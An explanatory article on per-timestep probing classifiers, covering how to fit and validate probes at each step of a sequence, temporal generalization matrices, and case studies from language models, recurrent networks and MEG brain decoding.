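# Per-timestep probes: measuring when a hidden variable becomes decodable within a sequence, and reading their confidence

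## What a per-timestep probe measures

A per-timestep probe is a small classifier fitted to a neural network's internal state at one step of a sequence. Researchers fit one probe for each step to find out when a hidden variable becomes decodable. For example, they might test whether a language model's activations still show halfway through a sentence that the subject was plural, or how early in a chain of reasoning an observer can predict the final answer. The method is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Neuroscientists use a similar method to decode what a person is seeing or doing from brain recordings, millisecond by millisecond.

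The network takes in a sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ one element at a time. The elements may be words, sensor readings or moves in a game. At each step, the network computes lists of numbers called activations. The hidden state $h_t$ is the vector of activations in a given layer at step $t$. It may have 256 entries in a small research model and 2,560 in a modest language model.

A latent variable $Z$ is a quantity that shapes or describes the sequence but that the network never receives as a label. In a well-known example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained a small GPT-style model on transcripts of Othello games, which list only the squares where players put discs. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Yet a probe on its activations classified squares as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, against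 about 53 per cent for always guessing "empty".

### The probe itself

The usual probe is logistic regression. When $Z$ has two possible values, A and B, the probe for step $t$ computes

$$p_t(Z = A \mid h_t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(w_t \cdot h_t + b_t)\big)}$$

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in $w_t$, adds up the products and a constant $b_t$, and converts the sum into a probability. A sum of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive sum gives a probability near 1. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights, and a softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add to 1. The probe is per-timestep because each step has its own $w_t$ and $b_t$. Those for step 5, for example, are fitted only on hidden states from step 5.

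To fit the probe's weights, the experimenter runs many sequences through the trained network, stores $h_t$ and the true value of $Z$ for each, and minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the probe gives to the true class. The network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. They also pointed out that this fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum.

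A good score on the sequences used for fitting is very weak evidence that $Z$ is decodable. With 2,560 activations and a few hundred sequences, a linear probe can nearly always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. So the experimenter scores the probe on held-out sequences. $Z$ is decodable at step $t$ if a stated kind of probe predicts it from $h_t$ on held-out sequences better than a stated baseline.

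A probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. On the same Othello activations, with the same labels, linear probes never got below a 20 per cent error rate, while a probe with an extra layer reached 1.7 per cent. A high score shows that the information is present in a form that this kind of probe can pick out. A low score is harder to interpret, because the probe may have missed information that is there. Alain and Bengio gave the example of a photograph of a lion printed as hexadecimal code, which contains the whole picture even though no human reader would spot the lion in time. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the information, and testing that takes a different kind of experiment.

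### Which kind of progress

Words like "step", "early" and "late" are ambiguous because they can refer to a network's layers, its training updates or positions in the sequence. Here they refer to positions in the sequence. A per-timestep analysis varies $t$ and keeps the layer and the trained weights fixed.

Probing across layers or across training steps gives similar-looking curves. Alain and Bengio probed successive layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier that doesn't process a sequence, and found that held-out error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that in the language model Pythia-6.9B, a probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural is close to its ceiling by training step 512, while the model's own output on the same question is still at chance. Step 512 here refers to the number of weight updates, not the 512th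 word.

The kinds of progress can also interact. Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, trained a 20-unit recurrent network to classify the direction of a monkey's reach from its neural firing, and fitted linear probes at different time steps throughout training. The probes changed little during the first 30 passes through the data. After that, probes at late time steps improved steadily and held their level on test data, while those at early time steps improved briefly and then got worse. A per-timestep curve therefore describes a network at one point in training, and the same architecture might give a different curve at another point. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, criticizes control theorists for routinely treating depth and token time as the same, although the layers form a fixed, deterministic cascade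 and token generation is a random process that can continue indefinitely.

### Settled facts and forecasts

What a probe's success means depends a good deal on when $Z$ gets its value.

A fixed latent has its value before the sequence starts, or at least before the stretch that the experimenter examines. One example is a cue that tells the subject of an experiment which task to do. Another is the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, once the subject has appeared. In "the dog that chased the cats", nothing after "dog" can change the number. The probe therefore recovers a value that is already set. If it fails, the network has not received enough evidence, has not kept the evidence, or holds it in a form that the probe cannot read. The sequence may only give hints about $Z$ and never state it, in which case even a perfect reader has to wait for the hints.

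An outcome latent gets its value only as the sequence unfolds, so a probe for it makes a forecast. The most disputed case is the final answer of a reasoning model, which Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, decode from activations while the model is still writing out its reasoning. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports forecasts of several behaviours, such as declining to answer or breaking a required format, from hidden states that precede the first word of output.

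*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) shows that such a forecast can be accurate and still leave room for interpretation. Di Cicco gave 444 programming tasks to a language model with four billion parameters and fitted a logistic probe to the hidden state at the last prompt token, to predict whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. About 40 per cent of the first attempts passed. On held-out tasks the probe reached an AUC of 0.881. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing.) Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation.

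The tasks ranged from easy to hard, so a probe that detected difficulty would predict success fairly well even if the hidden state held no trace of a solution. Di Cicco's control shows that length isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out difficulty. The result therefore doesn't establish that the hidden state already contained the finished program or a verdict on it.

Outcome latents also limit how accurate any probe can be. If a model samples its words at random, two runs can share the same $h_t$ and end differently, so no prediction from $h_t$ can be right about both. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) tracks how the distribution over a model's final responses changes with each token, and finds single tokens that change the likely outcome. An early forecast of 70 per cent may therefore be the best available. If the model always picks its most probable word, the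 prompt does determine the outcome, but the network may not yet have done the computation that leads to it.

A third kind of variable changes during the sequence, like the Othello board after each move. The probe's target then differs from step to step, and the probe tests whether the current value can be decoded from the network's activations at each step.

### Where the memory sits

If a variable's decodability rises and then falls over the sequence, the architecture determines whether this can mean that the network encoded the variable and later lost it.

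A recurrent network computes each new state from the previous state and the new element, with the same weights every time. Nothing else passes from one step to the next. If $h_t$ stands for that whole state, information theory puts a limit on what can follow:

$$I(Z; h_{t+1}) \le I(Z; h_t) + I(Z; x_{t+1} \mid h_t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity carries about another. The next state can hold at most the information about $Z$ in the current state plus whatever the new element adds. When the new element adds nothing, the information can only stay level or shrink, so the state cannot regain what it has lost. *Memory Caching* (2026) describes this as the central weakness of recurrent models, because a state of fixed size has to absorb an ever longer past and must drop some of it.

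In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) saw something similar in an LSTM, a recurrent network with an extra memory cell, trained to predict the next word in English text. They fitted a separate probe for each step between a subject and its verb, in sentences where a noun of the opposite number came three words after the subject. The probes' accuracy on the memory cell dipped only slightly at that noun when the model went on to prefer the right verb form, but fell below chance over the next two steps when it went on to prefer the wrong one.

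The paper's interpretation is that the state no longer contains the information. Accuracy below chance on a two-way question suggests overwriting more than erasure, because probes would score near 50 per cent if the state held no number information, but would be systematically wrong if it held the wrong noun's number. Probe accuracy on the badly handled sentences was already lower at the subject, before the distracting noun appeared, so some of the problem started earlier.

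Even in a recurrent network, a fall in the curve is only a hint of forgetting. The information may have moved to a layer the experimenter did not probe or, in an LSTM, from the hidden activations to the memory cell. It may also have changed into a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

The inference is weaker still for a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier position in every layer, and each new position can use all of them through attention. Step $t$ therefore draws on $t-1$ stored pairs per layer (*Transformer-FSQ*, 2026). Pakniyat proves that this growing store, the key-value cache, is an exact realisation of the model's internal state, and the hidden state at one position is a small part of it. That hidden state, like a recurrent state, depends only on elements up to $t$, so a probe there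 cannot use later elements. But later steps can also get information about earlier elements from the rest of the cache.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer transformer on short chains of arithmetic with three inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Between the question and the answer, the model passes through six "latent thought" positions, where it computes without producing words. Separate linear probes at each position could read $x_3$ almost perfectly where it entered the sequence, but largely could not read it across the six thought positions. Probes could read it almost perfectly again at the marker that closes the thoughts, and with an accuracy of about 0.85 at the position that produces the answer, compared with 0.02 for guessing.

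The gap could not have been a real loss of information if those positions had been successive states of a recurrent network, with nothing in between to reveal $x_3$ again. In the transformer, however, several attention heads at the answer position put heavy weight directly on $x_3$, so the model could retrieve the number from there. A dip in a transformer's curve shows that the variable is hard to read at that position, and a later rise may be retrieval of earlier information rather than a new inference.

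The two families now overlap. Some models mix recurrent layers with full attention, and *Memory Caching* proposes a method that lets a recurrent model save checkpoints of its state and read them later. In both cases, the current recurrent state is only part of the model's memory.

### Where the method came from

Two lines of work led to per-timestep probes, one in machine learning and one in neuroscience. Belinkov traces the machine learning line to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical properties. A year later, Alain and Bengio applied the idea to the layers of image classifiers and popularized the name "probe".

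Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema applied it to sequences in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017). Their recurrent networks processed spelled-out sums such as "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", and they wanted to know how the best network computed its answers. After the word "three", a system that worked out each bracket separately would hold −1, while one that kept a running total would hold 6. They trained linear "diagnostic classifiers" to predict both sequences of intermediate values from the hidden states. Across 5,000 long sums, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. Giulianelli and colleagues later fitted a separate classifier for every time step.

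They borrowed part of that design from brain research, where the practice was already common. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016) is a tutorial built around data from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic field many times a second. Twenty volunteers looked at pictures of animate and inanimate things, and a new classifier was trained and tested at each time point to distinguish the two categories. The recordings began 100 milliseconds before each picture appeared, as a check on the method. The brain could not yet hold any information about the picture, so above-chance accuracy in that period would have meant a fault in the analysis.

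King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014), in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, also tested each time point's classifier on data from all the other time points, a technique called temporal generalization. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* decoded a fixed latent, the task a cue had assigned, independently at each time point. The main difference from work on networks is that MEG sensors pick up a blurred and noisy trace of brain activity from outside the head, whereas an experimenter can copy a network's activations exactly.

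### A running example

The later calculations use one small artificial case. Before each sequence starts, a random draw sets $Z$ to A with probability 0.7 or to B with probability 0.3. The sequence then has eight symbols, each of them a or b. The first three come from a fair coin and have nothing to do with $Z$. From step 4 on, each symbol matches $Z$ with probability 0.8, independently of the others once $Z$ is given. A sequence with $Z$ = A might look like this:

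| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the symbol matches $Z$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Symbol | b | a | b | a | a | b | a | a |

A small recurrent network reads the symbols and learns to predict the next one without being given $Z$. The experimenter, who knows $Z$, stores the eight hidden states for many sequences and fits eight logistic-regression probes, one per step, to predict $Z$. The probability a probe assigns to a class is its confidence in that class, and a plot of confidence against the step is a confidence curve. The onset is the first step at which $Z$ counts as decodable under a stated rule.

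The latent $Z$ is fixed before the first symbol, but the network receives no evidence about it in steps 1 to 3. A probe at those steps can do no better than predict the base rates, 0.7 and 0.3, and the resulting score is called the prior level. By step 4 the network has seen at most one informative symbol, and by step 8 at most five. Five are not always enough to identify $Z$, because in about 6 per cent of sequences most of the informative symbols point to the wrong value.

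## Fitting probes step by step and testing them across steps

A per-timestep analysis starts with a trained network and ends with one held-out score for each step. In order, the experimenter

1. generates $N$ sequences with known values of $Z$, for instance 1,000 in the running example;
2. freezes the network, runs every sequence through it and stores $h_t$ at every step;
3. decides which steps of different sequences count as the same moment;
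4. divides the sequences, each one whole, into a training set and a test set;
5. rescales every activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using means and deviations from the training set alone;
6. fits one regularised probe per step;
7. picks the strength of the regularisation without looking at the test set;
8. scores each probe on the test sequences.

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. The fitting routine for step $t$ minimises

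$$-\frac{1}{N_{\text{train}}}\sum_{i}\log p_t\big(z_i \mid h_t^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\lVert w_t\rVert^2$$

where $i$ runs over the training sequences and $z_i$ is the true value of $Z$ for sequence $i$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights small, so the probe makes less use of weak patterns that may be accidents of the training set.

Choosing $\lambda$ by its test score would make that score too optimistic. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, instead chose among four penalties by five-fold cross-validation. For each penalty, it fitted the probe five times, each time on four fifths of the training data, and scored it on the remaining fifth. King and colleagues fixed the penalty in advance, at the same value for every time point. Using the same value also means that differences between steps cannot come from differences in the penalty.

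Preprocessing must also exclude the test set. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted from hidden states whether a coding agent would complete its task. In each round of cross-validation, they excluded the held-out tasks when standardising the states, reducing them to the 64 directions with the most variance, fitting a logistic probe and calibrating its probabilities.

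### Lining up time

A probe for step 5 is only useful if step 5 plays a comparable role in every sequence. It does in the running example, because the informative symbols always begin at step 4. Absolute step numbers also work for synthetic tasks with a fixed layout.

If the important event comes at different times in different runs, the experimenter can count steps from the event. Brain researchers do this when they count from the moment a picture or sound begins. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied a recurrent network that steers a simulated drone. A supervisor took over the steering at step 100 or 140 and gave it back 10 or 20 steps later, so step 130 came after the handback in some runs and before the override in others. Conrad and colleagues counted steps from the handback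 and scored their probes on steps 15 to 60 after it.

Without this kind of alignment, a single probe trains on states from both before and after the first clue. If the first clue arrives at step 4 in half the sequences and at step 6 in the rest, half of the step-5 states contain no information about $Z$, so the score of a probe trained at step 5 doesn't accurately describe either group.

A third option is to align steps by fraction of length, which suits written reasoning because traces vary widely in length. Token 100 of a 200-token trace is then matched with token 1,000 of a 2,000-token trace. However, the halfway point is unknown until the trace ends, so a probe aligned this way cannot make live forecasts. Length may also be related to $Z$, for example if hard problems lead to both long traces and wrong answers. If a bin such as "40 to 50 per cent" covers several steps of one sequence,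 the experimenter should average them or pick one, so that each sequence still contributes one row. With absolute steps, if some sequences end early, later probes are fitted to a different set of sequences than earlier ones.

### Why the split must keep sequences whole

In the running example, the experimenter has stored 8,000 hidden states, but only 1,000 come from step 5, one from each sequence. Those 1,000 are the whole sample for the step-5 probe, including the states set aside for testing.

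Even for a probe that trains on all eight steps together, 8,000 overstates the evidence. The random draw set $Z$ only 1,000 times, and the eight states of a sequence share one label and much of their content. A standard approximation from survey statistics puts the effective sample size at

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{NT}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between measurements from the same sequence. With $\rho=0.5$, the 8,000 states are worth about 1,780 independent ones. With $\rho=1$, they are worth exactly 1,000.

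The same holds for testing. The monkey-reaching data that Xie and colleagues used has 193 sequences of 600 steps each, 115 for training and 78 for testing. The test set contains 46,800 hidden states, but accuracy at any one step is measured on only 78 reaches, so an accuracy near 70 per cent has a standard error of about five percentage points. Because every step uses the same 78 reaches, errors at neighbouring steps are correlated, and a smooth accuracy curve can be five points too high along its whole length.

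Splitting these data by step would leak labels. Suppose an experimenter pooled all 115,800 states and put a random fifth in the test set. For almost every test state, the training set would then contain states from nearby steps of the same reach, all with the same label. A recurrent state usually changes little from one step to the next, so a flexible probe could score well by matching each test state to these neighbours, without learning anything about reach direction that carries over to a new reach.

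The running example is too simple to show the leak at its early steps. After three symbols, each a or b, the network can be in only eight states, and many sequences share each one, so no state identifies the sequence it came from. With real-valued inputs or natural text, almost every state belongs to a single sequence.

Fitting a separate probe at each step avoids the leak within a step, because each sequence contributes only one row there. The leak returns if the experimenter draws a new random split at every step and then tests the step-5 probe on step-6 states. If 80 per cent of sequences are used for training, about 80 per cent of the step-6 test sequences will also have been used to fit the step-5 probe. King and colleagues avoided this by never testing a classifier, at any time point, on a trial from its training set. They reasoned that noise in neighbouring brain measurements is correlated,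 so a classifier might transfer between time points even with no real information to decode.

Sometimes a train/test split needs to keep together a group larger than one sequence. Xie and colleagues also used smartphone motion data, in which 2.56-second windows overlap by half. The standard split puts 21 people in the training set and nine others in the test set. This keeps overlapping windows together and prevents a classifier from doing better on the test set because it has learned how a particular person walks. Similarly, if the claim is about new questions, all the answers a language model has sampled for the same question should go in the same set.

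### Separate, shared and attention probes

One probe per step is not the only possible design. A small model helps to compare it with the alternative of one probe for all steps. Suppose $Z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chances, and the network encodes it at step $t$ by shifting the hidden state a distance $s$ along some direction, forwards for $+1$ and backwards for $-1$. Every direction also has random noise with variance 1. The best linear probe for step $t$ measures the state along the direction of the shift. At another step $t'$, where the shift has the same size but its direction differs by an angle $\theta$, this probe has accuracy

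$$\Phi(s\cos\theta)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $s=1.5$ the values are:

| Angle between the two codes | 0° | 45° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the transferred probe | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Separate probes would score 0.93 at every step in this model, whatever the angles, because each one fits its own direction. They show when $Z$ is linearly decodable in some code, but not whether that code stays the same across steps. Each probe is also fitted on only $N$ examples, so some of the fluctuation in the curve comes from the fitting.

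A shared probe uses one set of weights, trained on the states from all steps. If the code turns by 90° between two steps, the best shared direction lies halfway between, and accuracy falls to 0.86 at both. If the code reverses, the two steps cancel out and the shared probe performs at chance, even though $Z$ is as decodable as before. When the code is stable, a shared probe has more data and puts every step on the same scale. Researchers can use it to find when information appears in one fixed format. Conrad and colleagues fitted one shared probe for each variable they wanted to decode.

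An attention probe combines the hidden states of many steps. In EleutherAI's version, the probe gives every state $h_j$ a relevance score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and forms a weighted sum:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot h_j+rj)}{\sum_{k\le t}\exp(q\cdot h_k+rk)},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_j\,(v\cdot h_j)$$

The fitting routine learns the vectors $q$ and $v$ and the number $r$, which shifts weight toward early or late positions. A probe with several "heads" has several sets of these parameters and adds their outputs. EleutherAI pools whole texts, but for a curve over time the sums must stop at step $t$, as they do here, so that the probe pools only the prefix.

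Pooling a prefix is a good way to test whether $Z$ is decodable from anything the network has stored so far. This matters for transformers, where later positions can use information from earlier ones, and in some reasoning models attention probes succeed where linear probes fail. But an attention probe can also combine evidence across steps itself, so a high score does not show that the network has combined it. If the network's hidden state in the running example held only the current symbol, a separate probe at step 8 would predict $Z$ correctly 80 per cent of the time. A probe that could pool steps 4 to 8 with equal weight would count the symbols and reach 94 per cent, although no single hidden state contains the count.

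A more flexible probe doesn't necessarily score better either. EleutherAI compared attention probes with mean-state and last-token probes on two small Gemma language models. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean-state probes on one collection of classification tasks, but on another they were not clearly better than last-token probes. A last-token probe is an attention probe with all its weight on the final position, so an attention probe could in principle have matched it, and its failure to do so reliably must come from the fitting. A failed attention probe is therefore weak evidence that the prefix lacks the information.

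Plain averaging is the simplest form of pooling. Mammen and colleagues averaged the states at the end of each action in an agent's run and fitted a single probe to the averages. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUC of 0.81 on command-line tasks, 0.84 on database queries and 0.71 on Python problems. The average covers the whole run except the final submission, including late turns when error messages may already have revealed the failure. A good score therefore doesn't show how early success became predictable.

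### The temporal generalization matrix

The experimenter can still use separate probes to check whether the code is stable by testing each probe at every step. The scores form the temporal generalization matrix, with a row for each training step and a column for each test step. In the running example, eight fits yield 64 scores. The eight on the diagonal, where the training and test steps are the same, make up the ordinary per-timestep curve.

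If the network keeps the value of $Z$ in one fixed direction, every probe trained at an informative step works at all the others, and the high scores form a square block. They form a diagonal band if the direction keeps turning, because each probe then works only near its own step. In the running example, a network that kept its running evidence in one direction would produce a block from step 4 to step 8. The rows for steps 1 to 3 would stay at the prior level, even in the column for step 8, because probes trained on those steps had nothing to learn. We therefore can't infer anything about the code at step 8 from their failure there. A failure to transfer is informative only between two steps that both decode well on their own.

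King and colleagues used the matrix to test two ideas about how the brain reacts to unexpected sounds. Nine volunteers listened to sequences of five sounds during a 306-sensor MEG recording. The fifth sound was either the same as the first four or different. In some blocks, 80 per cent of the sequences ended with a different sound, and in others, 80 per cent were five identical sounds. A sequence could be unexpected locally, because its last sound broke the run, or globally, because it was rare in its block. Five identical sounds were globally unexpected in a block where most sequences ended with a different sound.

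The researchers expected a local surprise to travel as an error signal through a series of brain areas, and a global one to produce a stable pattern in working memory. In simulated sensor data for the two cases, ten sources active one after another gave a diagonal band, and one source that stayed active gave a square. For the real data, they fitted a linear classifier (a support vector machine) at each time point, separately for each volunteer, with ten-fold cross-validation over 780 trials.

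On the diagonal, the two kinds of surprise had similar scores. The AUC for local surprise peaked at 0.70, about 120 milliseconds after the fifth sound, and classifiers could detect it for about 400 milliseconds. The AUC for global surprise was 0.66 at 350 milliseconds and stayed above chance until the recording ended at 700 milliseconds. Off the diagonal, the two differed greatly. A classifier for local surprise worked for only about 100 milliseconds on average, and did as well as classifiers trained at the test time for only about 50. Most classifiers for global surprise worked almost equally well at all other informative times, so their scores formed a nearly square block. Those trained before 350 milliseconds did slightly worse than classifiers trained at the test time, so the pattern was probably still changing a little.

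The local matrix also had a patch well below chance. A classifier trained at 114 milliseconds had an AUC of 0.71 at that moment and 0.34 at 200 milliseconds, so by then it tended to rank the two kinds of trial in the wrong order. In the small model above, this corresponds to an angle of more than 90°. Diagonal decoding never dropped to chance between these times, as it would have if a single pattern had changed sign and so passed through zero. The reversed scores were also weaker than the original ones, so King and colleagues concluded that the reversal was only partial and that a new pattern had appeared alongside it. They accepted that this early part of the matrix was messier than they had predicted, and that only the part from 150 to 450 milliseconds clearly fitted the simulated chain.

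Nine people is a small group, but the contrast in shape is large, and both matrices came from the same volunteers, sensors and trials. The exact width of the band deserves less weight because the researchers filtered out fast changes in the signal, which makes neighbouring time points more alike and widens any band a little.

A matrix can also contain two blocks with only partial transfer between them. In *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, 17 volunteers saw a cue for one of four tasks and, two seconds later, the object to which the task applied. Classifiers could decode the task during both periods. They transferred well within each period but much less between them, whereas the diagonal alone might have suggested that the brain held on to the cue and used it when the object arrived. Classifiers trained early in the cue period worked only for about the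 first 200 milliseconds after the object appeared, while those trained in the last half second before the object worked for most of the object period. The study interprets this as people turning the cue into a more abstract rule shortly before they needed it. The matrix supports the change of code fairly directly, but it cannot show that the new code is a rule. For that, the study relies on ruling out other explanations. For instance, classifiers trained before the object appeared could not have picked up the correct response, because nobody could know it yet.

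A code may also change for a while and then settle. Flounders, González-García and colleagues (2019), in *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, showed 18 volunteers degraded black-and-white pictures that most people cannot recognise until they have seen the original photograph. They trained classifiers to distinguish brain activity before and after the volunteers saw the originals. The matrix began as a wide diagonal band at about 300 milliseconds and became a square from about 800 milliseconds onwards. A classifier trained at 400 milliseconds did noticeably worse at other times than the classifiers trained at those times, but classifiers trained at 800 milliseconds or later did not.

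A probe can fail to transfer between steps even if the network's code for $Z$ hasn't changed. If every activation drifts upwards between two steps, the old probe's weighted sum may be positive for all sequences, and its accuracy then falls to the base rate. The probe may still rank the sequences perfectly, in which case the AUC, which depends only on ranking, doesn't change. The experimenter can also remove the drift by standardizing the states at the test step with that step's training-set mean and standard deviation. Changes in correlated noise can cause failures too. A good probe uses some activations to cancel noise in others, so it may fail when the noise changes, even though the network still encodes $Z$ along the same direction.

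### Lost information or a changed code

When a probe fitted at step 5 fails at step 8, either the state at step 8 no longer holds the information or it holds it in a form the old probe cannot use. The diagonal entry, from a new probe fitted and tested at step 8, helps to distinguish the two cases. If the new probe does well, the encoding has changed. If it also fails, $Z$ is no longer linearly decodable at step 8, though the information may still be present.

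Conrad and colleagues applied the same reasoning to two versions of a flight instead of two steps, so their study has no step-by-step matrix. Their network, an LSTM with 64 units, had to steer a drone past ten moving aircraft to its destination. The drone's sensors often went blank, and the destination was visible for only five of every 45 steps. A network without memory learned to succeed only about 10 per cent of the time, even with just three other aircraft. The researchers ran each simulated scenario twice from the same starting conditions. In the reference flight the network steered throughout, and in the interrupted flight a supervisor overrode it for a while. During the override, the network's hidden state kept updating, but from observations that its own commands had not produced.

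They fitted linear probes to reference flights in 250 scenarios and tested them on 250 others. Since the targets were quantities such as position and distance, they scaled each one to variance 1 and scored the probes with

$$D=1-\text{RMSE}^2$$

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. A perfect probe has $D=1$, and one that always predicts the average has $D=0$. In reference flights, $D$ was 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's current position and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest aircraft. The same quantities from 30 steps earlier were still decodable, at 0.55 to 0.64, so the hidden state contained a fading record of the past.

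A probe fitted to the reference flights might do badly on interrupted flights just because the code had shifted. Conrad and colleagues therefore defined two further measures. The "corrected gap" subtracts an estimate of the error that comes from using the reference probe on unfamiliar states. The "within-arm gap" compares probes that were each fitted to their own kind of flight. As an invented example, suppose the reference probe scores 0.80 on reference flights and 0.50 on interrupted ones. If a probe refitted to the interrupted flights scores 0.75 on them, most of the drop comes from a changed code. If the refitted probe also scores 0.50, a change between linear codes can't explain the drop.

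The corrected gaps were mostly positive. They were largest and most consistent for past quantities and the network's next command, and generally smaller for the current state of the world. This pattern is consistent with memory loss, since new observations can restore information about where the drone is now but not about where it was 30 steps ago. A change in encoding alone would not obviously make the gaps smaller for the current state.

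Conrad and colleagues point out that lower decodability doesn't prove that the information is permanently lost, and they recommend trying nonlinear probes next. Their probes read only the LSTM's hidden state, not its cell state, which is designed for long-term storage. In a separate analysis, the cell state's contents contributed most to the difference between the two flights' commands, so some of the missing history may have been stored there.

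The change in the hidden state seems to affect the flight. Conrad and colleagues sorted the interrupted flights into four groups by the size of their corrected gap. The interrupted drone failed where its reference twin succeeded in 39 per cent of cases in the group with the smallest gaps and 54 per cent in the group with the largest. When they copied the recurrent state from an interrupted flight into its reference twin at handback, without changing the drone's position, collisions rose by 4.6 per cent. The copied state included the cell state, so this result doesn't show that the variables the probes had read were responsible.

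### A probe for every step and every training epoch

Xie and colleagues fitted probes across training as well as across the steps of a sequence. Their method, MM-PHATE, maps how the units of a recurrent network change over both, and they used the probes to check what the maps suggested. At selected training epochs (passes through the data), they fitted a logistic probe at each of the 600 steps to distinguish eight reach directions. They plotted the accuracies in two heatmaps, one for the training sequences and one for the test sequences, with epochs on one axis and steps on the other.

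They also averaged accuracy separately for the probes before and after step 350, then subtracted test accuracy from training accuracy. At the early steps, where test accuracy improved only briefly, this gap grew considerably after the middle of training. Test accuracy peaked around epochs 50 to 60, and overfitting became pronounced after about epoch 90. The gap stayed smaller at the late steps.

Each probe mapped 20 activations to eight classes, so it had 168 parameters to fit on 115 training sequences. Some gap between training and test performance is therefore unsurprising. But the probes were the same size at every step and epoch, so a growing gap must come from the hidden states. The network had probably memorised peculiarities of its training sequences. The probes trained on the same 115 sequences, so they could exploit those peculiarities, which did not help on new reaches. An experimenter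 could separate the probes' overfitting from the network's by fitting and testing the probes only on sequences that the network had never trained on.

The network's design may help explain why the early steps did worse. A flattening layer sits between the LSTM and the output layer, which suggests that the output layer receives the states from all 600 steps. Training would then push every early state directly towards predicting the label, even if the monkey's neurons did not yet encode the direction.

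Late steps do better overall, as expected, since they have had more input. The decline at early steps is more informative, and a heatmap of training accuracy alone would not have shown it. The cut at step 350 calls for some caution because Xie and colleagues chose it after seeing where early and late steps diverged in their maps of the same network. But the full heatmaps, which don't depend on the cut, show the same trend. Estimated mutual information between hidden state and reach direction was also consistently higher at late steps.

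### 896 probes on latent reasoning

Liang and Pan also used separate probes to look for intermediate results in their arithmetic transformer. The model learned by a method called CODI. A teacher writes out its working, and a student learns to reach a similar hidden state just before the answer by way of the six latent thought positions. The task starts with $s_1=x_1$ and then applies

$$s_t=s_{t-1}\,x_t+1 \pmod{50}$$

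With inputs 12, 9 and 4, the intermediate result is $12\times9+1=109$, which is 9 modulo 50, and the answer is $9\times4+1=37$. A model that works step by step should have the 9 somewhere in its activations before it produces the 37.

A sequence with seven inputs has 16 positions to probe: the inputs, the two markers that open and close the thoughts, the six thoughts and the answer position. Liang and Pan probed four depths of the network at each position for 14 targets (seven inputs, six intermediate results and the answer), which required $16\times4\times14=896$ separate probes. Each probe was a linear map without a constant term, from 256 activations to 50 possible numbers. From about 5,000 runs per sequence length, they kept only those in which the model answered correctly. They used 64 per cent of these to fit the weights, 16 per cent to choose which version of the probe to keep, and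 20 per cent for the final score.

Chance accuracy is 0.02, but the best of 896 useless probes would typically reach about 0.035 by luck on 1,000 test sequences. The main results are far above that. In the task with three inputs, the intermediate result $s_2$ became decodable after the second layer at the marker that opens the thoughts. It stayed decodable, with accuracy close to 1, at all six thought positions, where $x_3$ largely could not be read.

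On longer problems, with five or more inputs, only the last intermediate result before the answer, or sometimes the last two, could be read reliably from the thought positions. When two were readable, the second-to-last appeared at the earlier thoughts and the last at the later ones. The model still solved such problems, but its thoughts showed no sign of a full step-by-step calculation.

One possible reason is that the arithmetic lets a model do well by concentrating on the last few steps. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50, for example, leaves only five possible remainders, so most of the earlier history no longer affects the answer. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge values by giving them the same remainder. Liang and Pan tested this explanation by replacing 50 with prime numbers such as 41, for which no multiplier merges values. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate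 result could no longer be decoded from the thought positions.

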